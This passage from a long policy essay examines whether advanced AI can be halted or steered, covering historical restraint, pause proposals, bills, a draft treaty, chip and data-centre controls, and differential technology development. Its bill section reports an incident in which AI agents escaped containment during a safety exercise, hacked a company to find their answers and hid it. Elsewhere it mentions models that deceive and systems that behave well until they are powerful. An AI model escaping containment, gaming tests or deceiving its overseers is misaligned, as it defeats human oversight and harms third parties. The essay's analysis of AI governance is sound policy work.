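| Condition | Gene splicing | CFCs | Biological weapons | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, at first | Fairly few, as it takes a chemical plant | No, many states could make them | No, many laboratories could try |
| Chokepoint | Research funding | Factories | None | Medical licences, in part |
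| Detectable violations | Partly, through colleagues | Yes, in the air | No | Rarely |
| Available substitute | Few, but the wait was short | Yes | Yes, other weapons | For many couples, embryo screening |
| Modest value to rivals | No | Yes, once substitutes existed | Fairly modest, in the view of some powerful states | Yes, so far |
| Experts agreed | Enough to pause | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, for now |

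Restraint lasted for decades in the three cases where rivals had a substitute or little to gain, but only for months in the fourth. Detection seems to matter less when few people want the technology, which may be why restraint on heritable editing has mostly held despite being hard to police. The Soviet Union cheated when it wanted a restricted technology and could hide it.

Four cases can suggest such a pattern but not establish it. All four are also famous, three of them largely because restraint worked. A list of failed bans, like the one Barnett and colleagues give, would make restraint look much less effective.

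### Whether restraint is common

The researcher Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a technology, because few remember the weapons that nobody built. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped to create the hydrogen bomb, planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never went beyond the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust". Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them.

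Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more study. Some are not restraint in the ordinary sense. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Engineers abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost. Maas also suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the limits of early batteries are a more obvious explanation. A shorter list would be more convincing. But his main point still holds, because some governments did give up weapons they could probably have built, and treaty commitments or worry about risk was sometimes the reason.

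In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues more broadly that the economic pressure to build things is weaker than people think. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries have slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. She adds that useful technologies can go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing around 300,000 Americans a year.

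Grace also uses a simple game to argue against the second premise. Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. A player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 units and nobody wins anything.

If your rival builds the technology, you lose 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back, so building is better. If your rival holds back, you lose 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back, so holding back is better. Each player does best by copying the other, and two players who trust each other can both stop.

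The result depends on the chance of disaster. With the same payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the rival does if the chance is below 45%, and should hold back regardless if it is above 90%. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds don't apply to any real technology. But the game does show that the second premise requires a rival that expects to gain from building, not just one that is able to build. The rival acts on its own estimate of the danger, so a government that is sure the risk is 60% will still face a race if its rival believes the risk is 5%. This is a good reason to think that agreement among experts matters.

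### Whether AI is too useful to stop

The usual reply to Grace and Maas is that the technologies on their lists were less useful than AI. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. According to Barnett and colleagues, the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They think AI has no substitute either, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country without it would soon fall far behind.

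Maas concedes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Unlike biological weapons, AI does have a possible chokepoint, in advanced chips, but it already earns money at every stage of development.

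The reply is strong, and the table above supports it, because none of its cases involves a technology that was irreplaceable, brought quick benefits and was stopped for long. But nuclear weapons are a weaker example for Barnett and colleagues than they suppose. Most of the states that started or considered a programme gave it up, even though the weapons are extraordinarily powerful. Some had an ally's promise of protection, which worked as a kind of substitute and which Trager sees as an important part of the system. Restraint did not stop nuclear weapons from existing, but it probably kept the number of countries that have them much smaller, which matters because a large part of the problem with a dangerous technology is who has it.

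Barnett and colleagues also allow that delay may be possible. They think it would be a mistake because AI could bring great wealth and new medical cures. This is a serious argument, but it concerns whether delay is desirable rather than whether it is possible. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago likewise rejects total determinism and thinks people can still influence which technologies come first.

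### What restraint has cost

Restraint can also be a mistake. From the 1970s to the 2000s, Grace writes, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people worldwide each year. Nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a working vaccine, but one that prevented only a tenth of these deaths would have saved 50,000 lives a year. People can picture those harmed by a bad vaccine more easily than those who die for lack of a good one, which probably makes such bans last too long.

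In hindsight, the pause on gene splicing was arguably also a mistake. Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. But the mistake did little harm, because the pause was short and the NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence came in. Berg thinks the caution even helped the field by winning public trust and heading off stricter laws.

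Federal rules allowed the US government to fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) only after review by an ethics board, and in 1980 the board lost its budget and closed. This blocked federal funding without anyone having to announce a ban, and Congress did not clear the way until 1993. Private clinics carried on with the work. Cook-Deegan points out that by refusing to pay for the research, the government had lost its best means of controlling it, or even of finding out what the clinics were doing.

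## Proposals to halt advanced AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, according to the text quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). No leading laboratory stopped or was forced to by a government. A second statement, in late 2025, set no time limit. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at mental work, until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

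On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years, and asked the major laboratories to slow down or pause for a time. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objected that three years after the first letter humans had not died out and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a weak objection because the letter's signatories asked for time and did not predict when a disaster would happen.

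A better criticism of the letter is that it had no means of making anyone stop. More recent proposals try to supply one, through national law, a treaty, control of chips or limits on building. (Others want only to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a research group, would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.)

### A ban in American law

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most sweeping AI bill in the US Congress. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written safety rules.

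The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle. Developers would have to send it their plans before starting work and get its approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves it.

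Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call both describe the bill's target as AI that exceeds human ability. The sponsors' summary defines it more broadly. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

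By late 2026 the best models matched or beat skilled people at much programming and mathematics and at most written exams, though they remained unreliable at plenty of ordinary office work. On a literal reading of the summary, that is probably a broad range of tasks, and the new agency would then have to supervise the destruction of products already on sale. The sponsors can't intend this, since Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs.

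Another part of the bill would be even harder for existing models to satisfy. It bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Some models already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. A court could read "deceive" narrowly, but the drafters would do better to define it in the bill.

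The ban would also not apply to anyone beyond the reach of American law. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect even without them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international deal. He answered that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address foreign competitors.

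Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants action on superintelligence, preferred "a more measured approach".

A bipartisan bill from July 2026 is much narrower. According to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle a model or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so it would exclude cheaper models, however capable. It also exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a system into misbehaving. Depending on the wording, this exemption might cover an escape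 like the one that hit Hugging Face.

### An off switch and a treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks that only a worldwide halt would be enough. It would start with an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance argues that countries could build this infrastructure before agreeing to use it, because it seems uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a catastrophic technology.

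MIRI may be too optimistic that governments would build the systems needed for a halt before deciding on one. This mostly means tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres, and a government that never intends to halt has little reason to let foreign inspectors in. But building these systems early would save years if governments changed their minds after an accident.

Four MIRI researchers have drafted the treaty that would use it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to produce a model:

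| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models.

To check compliance, governments would first find the world's AI chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size could break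 the rules, but even if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is generous, the cluster would take a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would interview them and would also rely on intelligence work and whistleblowers. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its AI projects.

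Scher and colleagues admit that a secret state project or a new method of building AI that needs few chips might still evade the halt. They also admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. They want the halt to last until researchers have a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), which could take decades.

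Delaying a halt until the danger is clearer would make it harder to enforce. Current models already help researchers build their successors. *AI breakout time* argues that a rogue developer who starts from a more capable model therefore needs less time to reach a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as which models they train.

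### Chips that cannot train

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a non-profit that warns about AI, wants to build the halt into the hardware. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) summarises a paper he wrote with a team of 26 researchers, which proposes what they call a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. Anyone who stole or smuggled one could not use it to build anything more advanced.

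Governments would still have to deal with existing chips. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them.

The remaining 0.1% could still be a problem. If the world had 10 million AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 would be missing. Together, they could reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, and 10²⁶ in about four months. Scher and colleagues make the general point that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

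The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and somebody would have to gather them in one place without anyone noticing. Proposals differ on how hard that would be. Krueger's earlier essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues that data centres are difficult to hide because they need so much power and cooling. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, which also proposes halting chip production, says that data centres are easy to hide, unlike chip factories. The difficulty must depend on size, since a building that draws as much power as a city is easier to notice than a few hundred chips in a warehouse.

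New chips are easier to control than those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to production. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, likewise finds new production considerably easier to track. It warns that this would change if the industry became more spread out.

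The plan would also take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that new hardware takes years to design and make, and that new AI chips take even longer to replace the old ones. Governments could order factories to stop immediately, but for years most of the world's chips would still be ordinary ones that can train models. The pause would depend on finding and monitoring those chips, which *The Closing Window* considers the harder part of the job.

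The design has another gap, because a chip that runs only approved models doesn't control what people use those models for. An approved model that was good at AI research could keep finding better training methods, which anyone with hidden chips could use during the pause and other developers could use once it ended. Krueger's proposal would stop developers from using the new chips to train models with these methods, but Scher and colleagues have reason to restrict the research too.

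### Data centres

The only halts that American governments have imposed are on building data centres. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centres, temporarily pausing new permits, The Contrarian's *Undaunted* reports. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*.

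Krueger reports that voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November. In Texas the same month, Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for an immediate moratorium, unseated Governor Greg Abbott.

A building moratorium is easy to police because builders need permits and everyone can see the site. But it does nothing about data centres that already exist, and developers can build in another state or abroad. Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop new construction nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Developers could no longer avoid a moratorium by moving to another state, but they could still build abroad, and the bill wouldn't affect existing data centres. Krueger himself says that a moratorium on new data centres isn't enough.

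The votes also don't show that people want to halt AI. A Washington Post reporter who analysed the issue told PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that the biggest concern was the environment, including water, pollution and land use, followed by energy prices. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity rates, water and jobs as concerns that cut across party lines. Other Brookings commentary treats data centres as a stand-in for AI, because they are the one part of the technology that people can see and vote on. Each explanation is probably true of some voters. Pollsters could separate the two groups by asking people whether they would accept a data centre that lowered their bills and used little water.

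The polls do not ask that. One found that 70% of voters oppose data centres "in their area to support artificial intelligence", and 30% favour them. The question mentions AI, but plenty of people would object to any large industrial building nearby. In another, nearly eight in ten preferred slower construction "to address environmental and community concerns", while two in ten wanted to build as quickly as possible to stay ahead of China and other countries. Each answer came with a reason attached, and neither reason was the danger of AI. (The result does suggest that the threat of Chinese competition has limited force with voters, at least when the alternative is a data centre down the road.)

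Krueger says that Americans across the political spectrum now favour a pause on AI development, and that most would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, including 70% of Democrats. These polls are more relevant, but he doesn't quote the questions, and for the last one he gives a figure only for Democrats. A pause "until Congress acts" could last only months, so someone could support it and still oppose the decades-long halt that MIRI wants.

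### Rivals, algorithms and lost benefits

Opponents of a halt usually argue first that if American laboratories stop, Chinese ones will carry on and take the lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead.

Scher and colleagues largely agree about a halt by one country. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years, so they conclude that a halt has to be global. Krueger says his plan would work without trusting China, which is partly right. An inference-only chip cannot train a model, whoever owns it, and inspectors can count chips. But China would first have to let inspectors in and accept the new chips, so the plan reduces the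 need for trust only after an agreement. As in Grace's game, a lot depends on whether the Chinese government believes that superintelligence would endanger China too.

Algorithmic progress is a more technical problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to a single chip in about two and a half years, and eventually monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary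 progress.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high.

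A law that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of those models. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower and would probably have caught many of them, though Kaplan did not say how far below 10²⁶ they were. His statement supports MIRI's view that a limit on computing will not last without a limit on research. Research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a good idea can fit on a page and because inspectors will learn less from interviewing researchers as AI systems do more of the research.

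Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A chip limit would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as training, but nobody knows how much time it would gain.

The benefits lost to a halt are harder to measure. Scher and colleagues list lost AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their treaty, along with damage to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and the loss of America's technological lead. They also accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence is more likely to concentrate power. Stopping all AI chip production would have greater drawbacks, and *We need a hardware moratorium now* admits that this would disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging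 and other scientific work.

MIRI replies that narrow AI could continue to help with biology and medicine. People could also keep using existing general models, which many firms have barely begun to build into their work, so the loss from a halt would be small at first. After twenty years it might be very large. If a more capable general model would have cured a common cancer in year five, every later death from that cancer would be a result of the halt. Whether a halt is worth such losses depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one.

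### Whether AI has an equivalent of enriched uranium

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the amount of state power a halt would require. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be.

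Kapoor and Narayanan mainly compare controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to contain dangerous capabilities would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, then perhaps the publication of research. They would rather build resilience, which spreads defences across society and doesn't depend on a single chokepoint.

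People who want a halt answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls their supply chain "the uranium supply chain of AI". Each side is right about a different task. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, so restricting chips is a possible way to enforce a halt on new models. Copying a model that is already public takes almost no computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan are mostly writing about copying, and about criminals and hostile states that misuse AI. Their essay is a strong argument against relying on secrecy once a capability exists, but a weaker one against trying to prevent the next capability.

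Their own test also gives mixed results for a halt. The Sanders and Casar bill acts on predicted harms, so it meets the first criterion. If the feared harm is misuse, the bill also restricts companies for what their customers might do, but if it is loss of control, the developer would be directly responsible. The bill would go through Congress in the ordinary way, as a treaty would go through the Senate.

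Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about escalation still seems right. Because algorithms improve, any limit on computing has to tighten over time or extend to research, and the draft treaty already covers research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop. MIRI has at least tried to answer with numbers, though its answer goes well beyond what Kapoor and Narayanan would accept.

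### How fast treaties come

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, show how slow negotiations over military AI can be. The talks began 13 years ago. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the head of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General had called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In the three years before that deadline, the expert group met formally for a total of 30 days, according to a UN transcript.

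The November 2026 agreement only starts the drafting of rules, and gives experts two years to produce a text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports that humanitarian groups warn that military AI is moving far faster than diplomacy.

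Two years is also how long Anthropic thought AI might take to start building its own successors. If that is roughly right, a superintelligence treaty negotiated at the pace of the weapons talks would come too late. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the weapons talks require consensus, so any government can hold them up. Scher and colleagues avoid this by having the United States and China make the main decisions, with other countries joining later. Two governments can move faster than a hundred if both want to. But the United States helped weaken the weapons agreement, and Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

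### Workers as a route to a ban

The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred (2025, in *Automation and its Discontents*) doubt the common expectation that a serious accident would make governments want to halt advanced AI. They point out that companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to, giving no warning.

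They think job losses are more likely to lead to a ban. If AI replaced many workers quickly, unions and small businesses would have an obvious reason to oppose it, and labour movements could press governments in many countries at once to ban frontier research. The argument depends on speed because, if jobs disappear gradually, some workers find new ones, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for not learning new skills.

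On this argument, people who want a ban might have to let automation speed up, and oppose policies such as a basic income that would soften its effects, so that workers become angry enough to act. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that the strategy is "ethically dubious". They warn that skilled people who had lost their jobs might turn to violence, and that unrest might bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely. The strategy could also fail, they add, if workers found out about it.

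Another objection is that dangerous AI might arrive before mass unemployment, since a laboratory can build a model much faster than firms can reorganise around it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors need to see profits before they pay for the next model, so AI should be widely used before it becomes dangerous. This reply was more persuasive when developers depended on steady sales. Investors can also fund years of research because they expect profits later, and a laboratory can use its best models internally without selling them.

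The history of machine breaking gives the proposal some support. Threshing machines caused more unrest where labourers had no other work nearby, which fits the idea that desperate workers resist hardest. But the Swing rioters won only a local delay, and the croppers could not keep shearing frames out of a single county. A ban on frontier AI would need workers to succeed in every country with enough chips to train a frontier model. They would also have to stop research, which is different from stopping firms from replacing people. A union might reasonably accept a guarantee of its members' jobs and let research continue.

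The data-centre votes suggest that broad opposition may not require mass unemployment. Opponents of data centres built a coalition across party lines while most Americans still had jobs, because the harms were local and easy to see. So far, though, the coalition has mostly won control over where data centres are built.

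## Influencing which technologies are developed

A society that cannot or does not want to halt a technology may still be able to influence which version people build and what they build first. This requires less of governments than a worldwide halt would, but somebody has to know which version is better while there is still time to choose it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge explained why technology is difficult to control. Early on, people can still change a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

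A technology becomes hard to control because people arrange so much around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that some of them also gain an interest in keeping it and will resist any change. Forecasts can make the problem worse. Collingridge described how electricity planners expected demand to grow and built extra power stations just in case. The extra supply encouraged people to use more electricity, which seemed to prove the planners right, so saving energy kept looking like the riskier choice. Companies that build data centres for the AI demand they expect may be in a similar cycle.

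Collingridge thought control was possible, and he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply. He distrusted projects that take years to build, come in very large units and need a lot of capital, features he found in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

Smaller units cost more in total because they give up economies of scale. Suppose a country can build one large power station for $1 billion, or ten small ones that together produce the same power for $120 million each. The small ones cost 20% more in total. But if the design has an unacceptable fault, the country finds out after spending $120 million instead of $1 billion. Ignoring delays, the small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of such a fault is above about 19%.

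*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this idea, in which a regulator limits how fast a technology can grow and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. Slower growth gives people time to learn whether the technology is harmful and to fix it if it is. The model assumes that fixing it is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is widely used. Adaptive limits remain the best policy in the model when both reasons for slower growth apply.

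The approach works only if small-scale use reveals the harm. A few thousand refrigerators full of CFCs would never have made a hole in the ozone layer. Each step must also be reversible. If an AI model causes unexpected harm, its developer can withdraw it if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but not if people have already downloaded its weights.

### Technology assessment

Another response to the Collingridge dilemma is to try to learn a technology's effects sooner. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies and advise legislators of both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding, and it closed. The office could warn Congress about a technology but had no power to change one, so it addressed only half of the dilemma. Its budget also depended on politicians whose favourite projects it might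 criticise.

Starting in the 1980s, Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment to bring assessment closer to the design work. In this approach, the people promoting a technology negotiate with regulators and critics while the design can still change. Genus and Stirling think the approach takes the politics of design seriously, but criticize it for focusing mostly on scientists, funders, officials and firms, and much less on ordinary citizens.

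A funder can also pay for criticism directly. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, the Dutch nanotechnology programme NanoNext organised critical research alongside its main work. The institute, which assesses technology for the Dutch parliament and public, also reports that three neonicotinoid insecticides passed their risk assessments and were banned only after scientists and campaigners had shown that the assessments were flawed.

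It is hard to say whether any of this changed what firms built, since nobody can observe the product they would have built otherwise. The Dutch approach at least gives critics access to the designers, which the American office never did.

### Putting protection first

Technology assessment usually looks at one technology at a time. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed also considering the order in which technologies arrive, and trying to develop protective ones before dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development.

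The order in which technologies are developed could matter even if people will eventually acquire every important capability, as Bostrom has suggested they will if science continues. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that ocean travel did not obviously have to come before vaccination, and that the opposite order could have spared the Americas enormous epidemics.

Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous one, like the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is but reduces the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced CFCs. (Inventing a vaccine is a way of shaping which technologies exist, while vaccinating people is adaptation, so the two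 responses often work together.)

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) also includes delaying or halting dangerous technologies in the strategy. Sandberg focuses on speeding up protective technologies, partly because researchers welcome new funding and oppose cuts.

Solar power is his best example of success. Governments and firms supported it as a substitute for fossil fuels long before it could compete on price. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of the original. Early subsidies therefore also made later panels cheaper. But this took decades of support, with the same goal throughout.

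In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate good technology from bad, because the parts of technology are so intertwined. He argued that only stopping all progress would stop the harmful kind, and noted that attempts to keep military science separate from open science had succeeded for "perhaps half a decade". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the essay.

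This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on one branch of research, but a weaker one to changing the order in which technologies are developed. If a defence takes three years to build, delaying the dangerous technology by five years is enough. Changing the order is harder when the defence can't be developed without the dangerous technology. For example, researchers may be unable to test a method for controlling deceptive AI until they have an AI system that deceives people.

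### How a funder could tell them apart

The strategy requires a funder to recognise a protective technology before anyone has used it. People have often got this wrong. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

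Sandberg argues that some cases are nevertheless clear. A funder can be more confident when:

- the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as with research that makes a virus more contagious
- the protective technology acts directly on the harm, without a long chain of other effects
- the technology improves gradually, so that earlier versions give some warning
- the work builds on methods that already exist.

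New encryption that can withstand quantum computers does well on these tests. Its developers know which attack to expect, and the encryption has few other uses.

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can protect or harm. A program that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an attacker break in. Whether it protects people depends on who gets it first and how quickly owners can repair the flaws, so a funder would have to consider the plans for releasing the program as well as the program itself. The funder could, for example, pay for repairs as well as the search for flaws, and insist that defenders get the program first.

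The development of general-purpose AI is harder still to influence. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably should prevent some accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to customers, whose payments help fund the next model, and to criminals.

Having many funders helps good projects, because a project needs only one of them to accept it. Suppose ten funders make their mistakes independently. If each has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, there is still a 97% chance that at least one will fund it. But if the project is harmful and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a protective one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Sandberg recognises both effects. A funder that is unsure whether a project is good cannot know which effect applies, so it should at least ask why the others rejected the project.

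### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a version called d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to build technology that favours defenders without giving more power to a central authority, because he thinks the authority may itself be the danger. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and any modern hospital can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people follow simple advice on masks and staying at home, and the disease dies out in two months.

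The story illustrates what he wants but doesn't show that it would work. Still, air filters would help against both natural and engineered diseases, and people could use them without first identifying an attacker.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. His critics in AI safety said that AI as capable as people might arrive in three years, and superintelligence three years after that. Nobody can replace the ventilation in most of the world's buildings that quickly, let alone secure the world's computers.

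Buterin first proposes making users of AI, and the companies that build it or offer it as a service, legally liable for the damage they cause. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to do serious harm. This would give every power company and laboratory a reason to improve its security, but it could also ruin a small hospital that had taken sensible precautions against an attacker far more capable than its staff.

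If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips could need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running. He is a leading advocate of defensive technology, but he accepts that a temporary halt may be needed to give it time to develop. Like any limit on chips, the halt would become less effective as algorithms improved. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in about two years.

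### Why firms automate

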